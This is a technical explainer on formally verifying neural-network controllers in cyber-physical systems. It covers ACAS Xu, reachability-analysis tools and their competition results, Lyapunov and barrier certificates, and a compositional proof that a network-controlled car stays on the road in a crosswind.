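# Programming-language support for verifying neural-network controllers in cyber-physical systems

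## Why verifying the network alone does not make the system safe

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or an infusion pump, software senses and acts on a physical process. The controller is the part of the software that chooses the actions. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, as explicit rules or equations, but a growing number of systems use a trained neural network instead, because it can learn a complicated strategy and still run fast enough for real-time use. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots as examples.

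Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Programming languages matter here because someone has to write the requirement in a form that a tool can read, and a system containing a neural network needs several tools, each with its own input language. Network verifiers have become powerful, and they prove statements about the network as a function from numbers to numbers. But the requirement people care about concerns the physical system, for example that a car stays on the road.

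### The control loop

In a cyber-physical system, sensors measure a physical process, which control engineers call the plant. The controller turns the measurements into an action, the action changes the plant, and the sensors measure it again. The controller and plant together make up the closed loop. Engineers usually model the plant with differential equations, which describe how quantities such as position, speed or blood concentration change over time.

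The network is much simpler than the full system. It is a function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ that takes m measurements and returns n numbers, and in the basic case it has no memory and no representation of time. Conventional software scales the sensor readings, translates the outputs into an action and decides how often to run the whole process.

Daggitt and colleagues write such a system as W(S(N)), where W is a model of the physical world, S the conventional software and N the network. The system property Φ must hold for the whole system, for instance that a car never leaves the road. A network property ψ relates N's inputs to its outputs and does not refer to the physical world. Proving ψ(N) is therefore a separate task from proving Φ(W(S(N))).

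### What a network verifier decides

A network property usually has two halves. The precondition P picks out a region of inputs, and the postcondition Q states what the outputs must look like there. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the network verification problem as deciding whether

for all x in ℝᵐ: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

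A verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q. It finds one, proves that none exists and the property therefore holds, or runs out of time.

Most of the difficulty in verifying a network comes from its activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers. A very common one is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every ReLU is fixed in one of those two states, the whole network becomes linear and ordinary linear programming can check it, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of these combinations by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and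 splits into two cases only on a ReLU that has needed repair several times. On networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting on about a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest.

The strongest current verifiers use the ranges of the inputs to compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the output range satisfies Q, the property holds; if not, the tool splits the problem and computes the ranges again for each part. α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type, won the field's annual competition in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

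Such tools will probably always fail on some queries, because the problem is NP-complete and nobody knows an algorithm for it that is efficient in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed this by encoding logical clauses as ReLUs. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can therefore compute a logical "or", and a network of them can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem about satisfying a list of three-way clauses. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is still hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications, and the expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that ReLU activations alone are enough to make it hard.

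### Property 3 of ACAS Xu

The standard example of a network property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built a lookup table of advice, but the table took over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (carry on) and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. These networks have served as a benchmark ever since, and the 2026 competition still included 186 queries about them, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

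Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues defined the precondition as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a nearly head-on course, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in a little under eight hours of computing.

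At those speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet less than one second after the situation the property describes. The system issues an advisory once a second. Its strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time, and a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet at the same altitude. So if the two aircraft are level and the intruder holds its course, every input that Property 3 covers leads to a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The property also permits a turn in either direction. It is a reasonable requirement for the network, but meeting it has no bearing on whether the two aircraft collide.

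In closed loop, these networks' earlier advisories do not always keep the aircraft out of such situations. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows this even under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The search worked backwards from the collision states and usually took less than a minute to find a path that began outside the system's operating range, more than 60,760 feet away, and ended in a near collision. In one case, the aircraft is slow and the intruder fast, and the aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range but still too late. A longer range might fix that. In a worse case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's track when the system turns it back into the intruder's path.

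Random testing rarely finds these failures. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. Their result applies only to an early prototype of the networks, not to the lookup table or later versions. It still shows that verifying the network alone does not make the system safe, because networks that satisfy Property 3 can steer aircraft into collisions.

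### A braking rule that holds and a car that crashes

The same thing happens in a system small enough to check by hand. Take a car whose network receives one measurement, the distance d to the obstacle ahead, and answers either "brake" or "carry on". A verifier has proved ψ: whenever d is less than 10 m, the network answers "brake". The car travels at v = 20 m/s, and its brakes slow it by b = 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

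v² / 2b = 400 / 10 = 40 m.

The car can crash even while the network satisfies ψ. If the network does not brake until the obstacle is 10 m away, as ψ allows, the car hits the obstacle about half a second later at √(400 − 100), or 17.3 m/s.

Nobody could find the fault by inspecting the network. In a delivery vehicle with the same brakes and a top speed of 9 m/s, the same network's rule works, because the vehicle stops in 8.1 m. The car would also be safe on a dry road if its network were retrained to brake at 42 m, which is the stopping distance plus the 2 m that the car covers between two sensor readings a tenth of a second apart. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 80 m to stop and crashes again. Which ψ is worth proving depends on the speed, the brakes and the sampling rate, all of which belong to W and S.

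### How long a guarantee lasts

If the car in the first version of the example starts 100 m from the obstacle, it covers 80 m in the first four seconds and crashes about one second later. A tool that follows the closed loop for only four seconds will correctly report no collision. A guarantee that covers a fixed number of steps or seconds is called a bounded-time guarantee. It may be enough for a manoeuvre with a definite end, such as docking. A car or an insulin pump operates with no definite end, so the aim is infinite-horizon safety, which covers all future time.

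No tool can follow a system forever, so infinite-horizon proofs usually rest on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the braking car, one such set is the states in which v² ≤ 2bd, from which the brakes can still stop the car in time. For every metre travelled under braking, v² and 2bd both fall by 2b, so the inequality stays true until the car stops. Since v² is never negative, neither is d. This argument covers all future times, provided that the controller starts braking before the car leaves the set, which depends on the network.

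Daggitt and colleagues use the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Their theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Tools that analyse the closed loop automatically, by computing the states it can reach, usually give guarantees only for a bounded time, and their performance drops quickly as that time grows. Daggitt and colleagues say such tools would not help prove this theorem.

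### Separate tools for the physics, the software and the network

Theorem provers are well suited to proofs by invariant. In a theorem prover, such as Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda or Lean, a person writes definitions and theorems and guides the proof, while the program checks each step. Its language can express induction, calculus and more or less any other mathematics, but the proofs require human labour. A network verifier, by contrast, needs no guidance but accepts little beyond linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs.

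Theorem provers and network verifiers cannot easily do each other's work. Reasoning about a network inside a theorem prover is hard because what the network has learned is stored in thousands of numerical weights, and no part of it represents a quantity such as velocity or stopping distance that a lemma could describe. A typical network query cannot express a differential equation or "at every later time". Property 3, for example, becomes a handful of intervals on five inputs and a comparison of five scores.

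For the conventional software, languages such as SPARK and JML let programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to each function, and automatic tools then check the code against them. Although a deployed network is also code, Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of neural-network code. Specialised tools such as KeYmaera X verify the plant, which combines continuous motion with discrete switching. A full safety argument for one car may therefore need a differential-equation model in one language, software contracts in a second and a network query in a third. Each part can pass its own tool's checks even if the parts define "distance" differently.

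### Five missing language features

In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues argued that such problems require better languages as much as faster algorithms. They identified five features that network verification needed.

One is rigorous semantics, a mathematical definition of what every statement in a language means. At the time, VNN-LIB, the common format for network queries, had neither a rigorous semantics nor a formally defined syntax. Without a rigorous semantics, nobody can prove that a translation into the format is correct. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing.

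Another problem is the embedding gap, the lack of a proved link between properties in real-world units and properties over the network's normalised vectors. Suppose the car's software divides every distance by 200 before passing it to the network, so that 10 m in the safety argument becomes 0.05 in the verifier's query. If an engineer later changes the divisor but forgets to update the query, the verifier will still return a valid proof, but of the wrong property, because 0.05 no longer represents 10 m.

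The implementation gap is the difference between the network that the verifier analysed and the code and arithmetic that run on the device. Many verifiers use real-number arithmetic, but devices use finite-precision arithmetic, in which (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Researchers have constructed floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier had proved over the reals.

The verifier itself may also be wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which returned one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but outsiders can check a "holds" verdict only if the tool also produces a proof certificate that a small, separate program can confirm. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "holds" verdicts as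 a longer-term goal.

The last feature is training based on the specification. Ordinary training fits a network to example data, but a network can fit the data and still violate ψ. A compiler can instead turn ψ into a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that training and verification use the same specification. When people write the loss function and the verification property separately, the two can become inconsistent, and this has happened even for simple properties.

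Cordeiro and colleagues then compared eight existing tools against the list. Vehicle and CAISAR are specification languages for networks; α,β-CROWN and Marabou are network verifiers; QEBVerif and Aster handle networks with low-precision integer arithmetic; and CBMC and ESBMC are general software verifiers.

| Feature | Existing tools with at least partial support, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Rigorous semantics | Vehicle, CAISAR, CBMC, ESBMC |
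| Support for the embedding gap | Vehicle |
| Support for the implementation gap | Several, including CAISAR, QEBVerif, Aster, CBMC and ESBMC |
| Proof certificates | Marabou; CBMC and ESBMC (general-purpose proofs) |
| Training tied to the specification | Vehicle |

No tool had more than three of the five features. α,β-CROWN had none, which is understandable because the competition gives points for correct answers within a time limit and none for these features. The table deserves some caution as a ranking, because developers of Vehicle and CAISAR were among those who chose its criteria. It is more persuasive as a description of what researchers had worked on by early 2025. Several groups had worked on the arithmetic below the network, but only one of the eight tools addressed the conversion from the network's vectors back to metres and seconds, on which the braking car's safety depends.

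## Computing everything the closed loop can reach

The proof about the braking car's network left out the car's speed, brakes and sampling rate. One remedy is reachability analysis, which models the network and the plant together and computes every state they can reach. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers. This method needs no separate network property ψ, so nobody has to work out in advance what the network must guarantee.

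The tool starts from a set of states, because nobody knows the exact starting state. It bounds the commands that the network could issue anywhere in that set, then uses the plant's differential equations to bound the states that the system could reach after one control period, the time between two runs of the network. It repeats both steps from the resulting set. It must also enclose the states that the system passes through between runs, or it could miss a collision in the middle of a period.

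Tools can rarely compute the reachable sets exactly, so they compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. This over-approximation can cause false alarms, but the tool will not miss any unsafe state that the system can reach.

### Two control periods by hand

Take a cart on a straight track, and let x be its distance in metres from a target. The network sets the cart's velocity u, so the plant is dx/dt = u. The network has two ReLUs and computes

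u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x),

which is simply −x. It runs every half second and the cart holds the commanded velocity in between, so each period changes x to x + 0.5u. The cart starts between 1 m and 2 m from the target and must never go more than 0.5 m past it, which means that x must not fall below −0.5.

The simplest description of a set is an interval. At the start x lies in [1, 2], so u lies in [−2, −1]. Interval arithmetic adds the two lowest values and the two highest:

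[1 + 0.5 × (−2), 2 + 0.5 × (−1)] = [0, 1.5].

In the second period u lies in [−1.5, 0], which gives

[0 + 0.5 × (−1.5), 1.5 + 0.5 × 0] = [−0.75, 1.5].

The tool cannot rule out an overshoot of 0.75 m, so it reports "unknown". The cart is actually safe. Each period halves its distance from the target, so the true sets are [0.5, 1] and [0.25, 0.5]. The tool overestimates these sets because it treats position and velocity as independent. Its worst case is a cart at 0 m with the velocity that the network would command at 1.5 m. The computed interval widens by half in every period. After ten periods it is nearly 58 m wide, while the true set is 1 mm wide.

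Splitting the starting set reduces the error. If the tool analyses [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] separately, the lowest position after two periods is −0.25, which is good enough for this property. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables, since halving the range of each of n variables produces 2ⁿ separate problems.

### Set representations and their costs

Intervals take little computation and only two numbers per variable, but they don't capture how variables depend on each other. A zonotope captures these dependencies by expressing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. With one unknown e, the cart's starting position is 1.5 + 0.5e and its velocity is −1.5 − 0.5e. Adding half the velocity to the position gives 0.75 + 0.25e, whose range is exactly [0.5, 1].

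This is exact only while every ReLU stays in one of its two states. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 1, its output lies somewhere between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The tool then replaces the output with z/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where e₂ is a new unknown. Every such neuron adds an unknown in every period, so tools must occasionally merge some unknowns, which loses more precision.

Zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit poorly around the curved sets that nonlinear differential equations produce. A Taylor model describes such a set with a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus a small interval that bounds the remaining error. However, a polynomial of degree 3 in 12 variables can have 455 terms, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. Polynomial zonotopes extend zonotopes by allowing products of the unknowns, so they can describe curved sets. Star sets extend zonotopes by putting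 linear constraints on the unknowns, so a tool can cut a set in two exactly where a ReLU switches.

| Tool | Representation for the network | Representation for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| NNV | Star sets | CORA's methods, if the plant is nonlinear |
| POLAR | Taylor models | Taylor models |
| Verisig | A hybrid system equivalent to the network | Taylor models |
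| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds from a network verifier | Taylor models |
| immrax | Linear bounds from a network verifier | Intervals or polytopes |

Verisig, one of the older tools, rewrites a sigmoid network as a hybrid system, a model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches. It can do this because the sigmoid, a smooth activation function, is the solution of a differential equation. Verisig then passes the whole loop to Flow\*, an existing analyser for hybrid systems. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early approaches that translated the network this way frequently had large over-approximation errors.

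*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the trade-off behind the other designs. CORA and POLAR use one representation throughout, so they can reason about the network and plant jointly, but they must analyse the network with techniques made for plants. CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the network with techniques made for networks, which scale better, but they must combine two kinds of description in every period.

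### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Its neural-network category, AINNCS, ran for the eighth time in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach performed on 12 benchmarks, with all four tools running on the same 64-core server. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and the time horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

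The table gives running times in seconds for the main benchmarks that at least one tool tried to prove safe. A dash means the tool did not verify the benchmark.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control periods) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), ReLU network | 4 | 20 s (20) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
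| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | 1 s (20) | – | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 | 135 | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
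| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | – | – | – |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s (500) | 227, from a smaller starting set | – | – |

The cruise-control benchmark is similar to the braking car. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds the network must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance its own car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools verified this in a few seconds or less.

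The choice of method made a large difference on the quadrotor. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, although its simulations suggested the controller was correct. The set representation probably explains part of the gap, but the tools also differ in other ways.

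No tool that tried the spacecraft docking benchmark could verify it. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. Approximation error also seems to matter. CORA's reachable set grew rapidly over time even though its simulations looked stable, and JuliaReach could verify the benchmark after halving the range of initial velocities. In CartPole, a network that balances a pole on a cart runs every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 periods. CORA's proof covers 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, which is under 3% of the starting volume.

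Tools can refute a property much faster than they can prove one, because a single run that violates it is enough. All three tools in the table found violations in the airplane benchmark within seven seconds. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the property, CORA confirms the violation with a reachability computation from that run's starting point, because ordinary simulation contains numerical error.

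The results for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, cover only part of the specification. The specification allows the pilot to choose among several accelerations after each advisory, but the tools followed one fixed rule per run, always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. They verified two of four initial climb rates under the first rule and one of four under the second. A violation means that the altitudes come within 100 feet of each other during the first ten seconds, which is less alarming than it sounds because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from crossing.

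Progress from 2025 to 2026 was modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware, and the four returning tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It verified cruise control in 27 seconds and the single pendulum in 99 seconds, after dividing the pendulum's starting set into 1,400 regions, but it could not decide several of the harder benchmarks. Earlier gains were larger, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded speed-ups of up to tenfold.

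### Reducing the approximation error

The usual way to deal with approximation error is to split the set of states into smaller parts, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of variables. Another way is to train a network that is easier to analyse. The two navigation networks have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on whole sets of uncertain states instead of individual points. CORA verified that one about 180 times faster than the other.

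Tools can also preserve more of the relations between variables. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, joins all the control periods into one computation graph, which preserves the link between a state and the command it caused throughout. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between linear bounds and analyses the whole graph much as a network verifier analyses a network. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a state variable or considers the two cases of a ReLU separately. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over existing tools. However, CLIPPER models the plant in discrete steps, so its proof applies to the differential equation only if the modelled disturbance is large enough to cover the discretisation error.

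### From a few seconds to all future time

Computing the reachable states over a bounded time can sometimes prove a claim about all future time. If every state in a starting set is back inside that set one period later, they are also inside it after every later period. The set is then an invariant, provided the system also stays inside it between samples. This argument requires a network with no memory and a plant whose dynamics do not change over time.

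The cart has such a set, [−2, 2]. Interval analysis cannot prove this, because it bounds position and velocity separately, each by [−2, 2], and returns [−3, 3] for the next position. The proof succeeds with a zonotope. Both ReLUs may switch, and each adds an error of up to 0.5, so the network's output is −x give or take 1. The next position is then 0.5x give or take 0.5, which lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This is looser than the true range, [−1, 1], but it fits inside [−2, 2], and the cart also stays within [−2, 2] between samples. The two limits of reachability analysis are therefore connected, because too much approximation error stops a tool from recognising that a set is invariant.

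Many systems have no convenient box that maps into itself, so researchers look for a function that describes a better-shaped set. A barrier function B is at most 0 on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones, and if B(x) ≤ 0 at one step, the same holds at the next. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains no unsafe states. Engineers can also combine the methods, using reachability analysis to show that the system enters such a set within a few seconds and the barrier function to show that it stays safe afterwards.

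A Lyapunov function V proves stability, which means that the system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target. At every other state x, V(x) must be positive and larger than V(g(x)), where g(x) is the state one period after x. For the cart, V(x) = x² works because each period divides V by four.

For harder systems, researchers train a second network to serve as V or B. They need not trust the training, since a verifier checks the result, but the check has to cover every state in a continuous region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how α,β-CROWN does this. The user combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into one function,

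F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)),

and the verifier tries to prove that F is positive throughout a box of states. It bounds F from below with a linear function and, as with an ordinary network query, splits the box when the bound is too loose. It can handle tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. Alternatives include general constraint solvers, mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks and sum-of-squares methods for polynomials. Li and colleagues say that these typically scale poorly, and that the last two work only for problems with a particular structure.

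Near the target, F approaches zero and no bound can keep it strictly positive, so the check needs a tolerance. The example code in the tutorial verifies

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1 V(x) < 10⁻⁶

for all x in [−2, 2]². It follows that V shrinks by about a tenth in each step until it is near 10⁻⁵. The system therefore settles close to the target, but the inequality does not prove that it reaches the target itself.

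The inequality also applies only inside the box, and a state near the edge could leave in one step. Developers usually choose a level c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie within the box, and claim the guarantee only for those states, which may be a much smaller region. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the controller may be fine and the learned certificate bad. Developers often add the counterexample to the training data and try again.

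The certificate still has to cover the whole region, so the number of state variables remains a problem. Cutting each of the quadrotor's 12 variables into just four ranges would produce nearly 17 million boxes. Proving invariants by hand in a hybrid-system logic avoids this enumeration but takes human effort.

### Describing the loop to a tool

Most of these tools automate the analysis by doing all of it in one programming language. Daggitt and colleagues cite CORA, which uses MATLAB, and POLAR-Express, a later version of POLAR that uses C++. JuliaReach users work in Julia, and immrax uses JAX, a numerical library for Python. For α,β-CROWN, the user writes the closed loop as a PyTorch module, much like an ordinary network, and states the property in a small language embedded in Python. The input condition in one example is `(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0)`. Switching from a Lyapunov condition to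 another property usually means changing a few lines.

Moving to another tool takes more work. The competition's organisers distribute most networks in ONNX, a common file format, but the plants as plain MATLAB functions and the properties as a text file. Each team then rebuilds the problem in its own tool. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach could express VerticalCAS, which switches between nine networks in discrete time, so their developers wrote custom algorithms for it. VNN-LIB describes queries about networks, but no equivalent exists for closed loops. Sasaki and colleagues suggest creating one, or a single file that records the control period, the specification and how the controller and plant connect.

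Those details can change the answer. In the benchmarks, the network runs at fixed intervals and the plant holds each command until the next one. immrax does not support this and instead models the network as reacting continuously. It found a violation in the single pendulum benchmark, which the other three tools verified. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation found by immrax in their results table but describe the benchmark as verified in the text.

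The unicycle has a subtler mismatch, because its equations include a small bounded disturbance that JuliaReach's developers modelled as an unknown constant. Their proof therefore does not cover a disturbance that varies over time. Scaling can also cause errors. One TORA network needs 10 subtracted from its output and the other two need theirs multiplied by 11, while the docking network has its scaling built in as extra layers. An engineer who copies only the ONNX file and the differential equations to a new tool could therefore verify the wrong loop without getting an error message.

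## Splitting a system proof at the controller's interface

Reachability analysis treats the network and the plant in one calculation. The alternative, which Daggitt and colleagues call the compositional approach, is to prove one statement about the network and another about everything around it, then combine them. It requires a network property ψ that a verifier can prove and that is strong enough to ensure that the whole system is safe.

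### The composition rule

The network proof establishes

ψ(N).

The system proof establishes that

for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

Together they imply Φ(W(S(N))), the safety of the actual system. The system proof holds for every function that meets its condition, and the network proof shows that N meets it.

The system proof does not involve the network's weights, because f stands for any function with the right inputs and outputs, such as a network, a lookup table or a handwritten formula. The only fact about f that the proof may use is ψ(f). A person can therefore do the system proof in a theorem prover without representing the network there. A network verifier handles the network proof and needs no information about the plant. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to run the verifier again.

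The braking car's network was proved to satisfy ψ, but the system statement was false because a function can satisfy ψ and still crash the car.

### A car in a crosswind

Boyer, Green and Moore proved that a short program keeps a vehicle within three units of a straight course in a variable crosswind (*The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, 1990). Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues replaced the program with a network of over 20,000 nodes and made the position sensor imperfect (*Vehicle*, 2022).

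The road is 6 wide and p is the car's distance from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other. The car is on the road when |p| ≤ 3. Time passes in steps, and a prime marks the value one step later:

- The wind speed changes by d, which is at most 1 in either direction: u' = u + d.
- The car moves with its own sideways velocity v and the new wind: p' = p + v + u'.
- The sensor reads the new position with an error e' of at most 0.25: s' = p' + e'.
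- The controller c takes the new and previous readings and adjusts the velocity: v' = v + c(s', s).

All these quantities start at zero. The wind may become arbitrarily strong as long as it changes gradually. The system property Φ is that |p| ≤ 3 at every step, for any wind and sensor behavior within their limits.

The network property ψ is that, for all readings s and s' between −3.25 and 3.25,

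|c(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25.

To interpret this formula, suppose the sensor is perfect and the wind holds steady. The car has just moved by p' − p, so if the controller does nothing, the car will move by the same amount again and arrive at 2p' − p. To bring it to the centre line instead, the controller must change the velocity by −2p' + p. The controller only has the readings, so its best estimate of this command is −2s' + s. The property ψ requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of that estimate. The controller needs two readings because one is not enough to determine which way the car is drifting.

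### Deriving the bound

Let δ be the network's deviation from the ideal command, so that c(s', s) = −2s' + s + δ. Take three successive positions p, p' and p'', and let d now be the wind shift just before p''. Then

p'' = p' + v' + u'' = p' + v + c(s', s) + u' + d.

The sum v + u' is the distance the car moved in the previous step, which is p' − p. Substituting it gives

p'' = 2p' − p + c(s', s) + d.

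The wind speed and the car's velocity have both dropped out, so it does not matter how large they become. Next, replace the command with −2s' + s + δ, and the readings with p' + e' and p + e:

p'' = 2p' − p − 2(p' + e') + (p + e) + δ + d = −2e' + e + δ + d.

The earlier positions cancel as well. The car's next position depends only on two sensor errors, the network's deviation and one wind shift, so

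|p''| < 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3,

which is half the road's width.

Suppose the car drifts from 1 to 2 while the sensor reads 1.2 and then 1.8. The ideal command is −2 × 1.8 + 1.2 = −2.4. The network returns −2, so δ is 0.4. If the wind held steady, the car would move to 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, but the wind shifts by 1 and pushes it to 2. The formula also gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.

### The induction

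The bound relies on ψ, and ψ only covers readings up to 3.25. The proof must therefore also show that the sensor never gives a reading outside that range.

If the car is on the road at two successive steps, p and p' are both between −3 and 3. Each reading differs from the true position by at most 0.25, so both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25 and ψ applies. The calculation above then shows that p'' is on the road too. Since p' and p'' are also successive positions on the road, the same argument applies to the next step and every step after it. How the network behaves on readings outside −3.25 to 3.25 doesn't matter, because the network never receives them.

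The induction also needs two starting positions on the road. The car begins at 0 with no wind and no sideways velocity, so its next position is the first wind shift, which is at most 1. Both positions are on the road, and the initial reading is exact.

The starting state matters because if a wind of 5 were already blowing and the car had no sideways velocity to offset it, the car would be at least 4 from the centre after one step, before the controller issued its first command.

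The same proof can be written as an invariant with three conditions: |p| ≤ 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + u| ≤ 2. The sum p + v + u is the car's position at the next step if the wind stays constant. The invariant allows arbitrarily strong wind as long as the car's velocity nearly cancels it. A method that bounds v and u separately could not describe this set, because neither has a limit.

That completes the system proof. For the network proof, Marabou searched for outputs that were too high and for outputs that were too low. Daggitt and colleagues report that the two searches took about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop in 2022.

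### Changing the sensor or the wind

With a sensor error of up to r and a wind shift of up to w, the same derivation leaves the network a tolerance of

3 − w − 3r.

The sensor error counts three times because the ideal command uses the current reading twice and the previous one once. The range of readings that ψ must cover also changes to 3 + r.

| Wind shift w | Sensor error r | Readings ψ must cover | Network's tolerance |
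|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | up to 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | up to 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.3 | up to 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | up to 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | up to 3.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 0.3 and keeps the old network. The verifier's result is still true, but the worst case is now 0.6 + 0.3 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.15, which would put the car off the road. The car might still be safe, since the network's actual deviation may be well below 1.25. To prove that it is, someone has to run the verifier again with a tolerance of 1.1 and a wider range of readings.

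With a wind shift of up to 1, the tolerance reaches zero when the sensor error is two thirds. If the error is larger, the car can leave the road even when the controller computes the ideal command exactly.

### Weak and strong network properties

Many properties could serve as ψ. A stronger property rules out more functions, which makes the system proof easier and the network proof harder.

At one extreme, ψ could require the network to return exactly −2s' + s. The system proof would then show that the car stays within 1.75 of the centre, but training is unlikely to produce a network that meets the requirement exactly. At the other extreme, ψ(f) could be Φ(W(S(f))), meaning that f keeps the car on the road. The system proof would then be trivial, but the network proof would be the original problem, including wind and infinite time, which a network verifier cannot handle.

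The tolerance of 1.25 lies between these extremes, and a weaker property would also work. If the sensor reads 3.25 and the car is on the road, the car must be at exactly 3 and the error exactly 0.25. With that error, the derivation shows that the network's output could safely be up to 2.25 above the ideal command at that reading, though still only 1.25 below it. More networks would satisfy a property that allowed this wider range, but the system proof would need extra cases, and the verifier would have to check a tolerance that varies with the reading.

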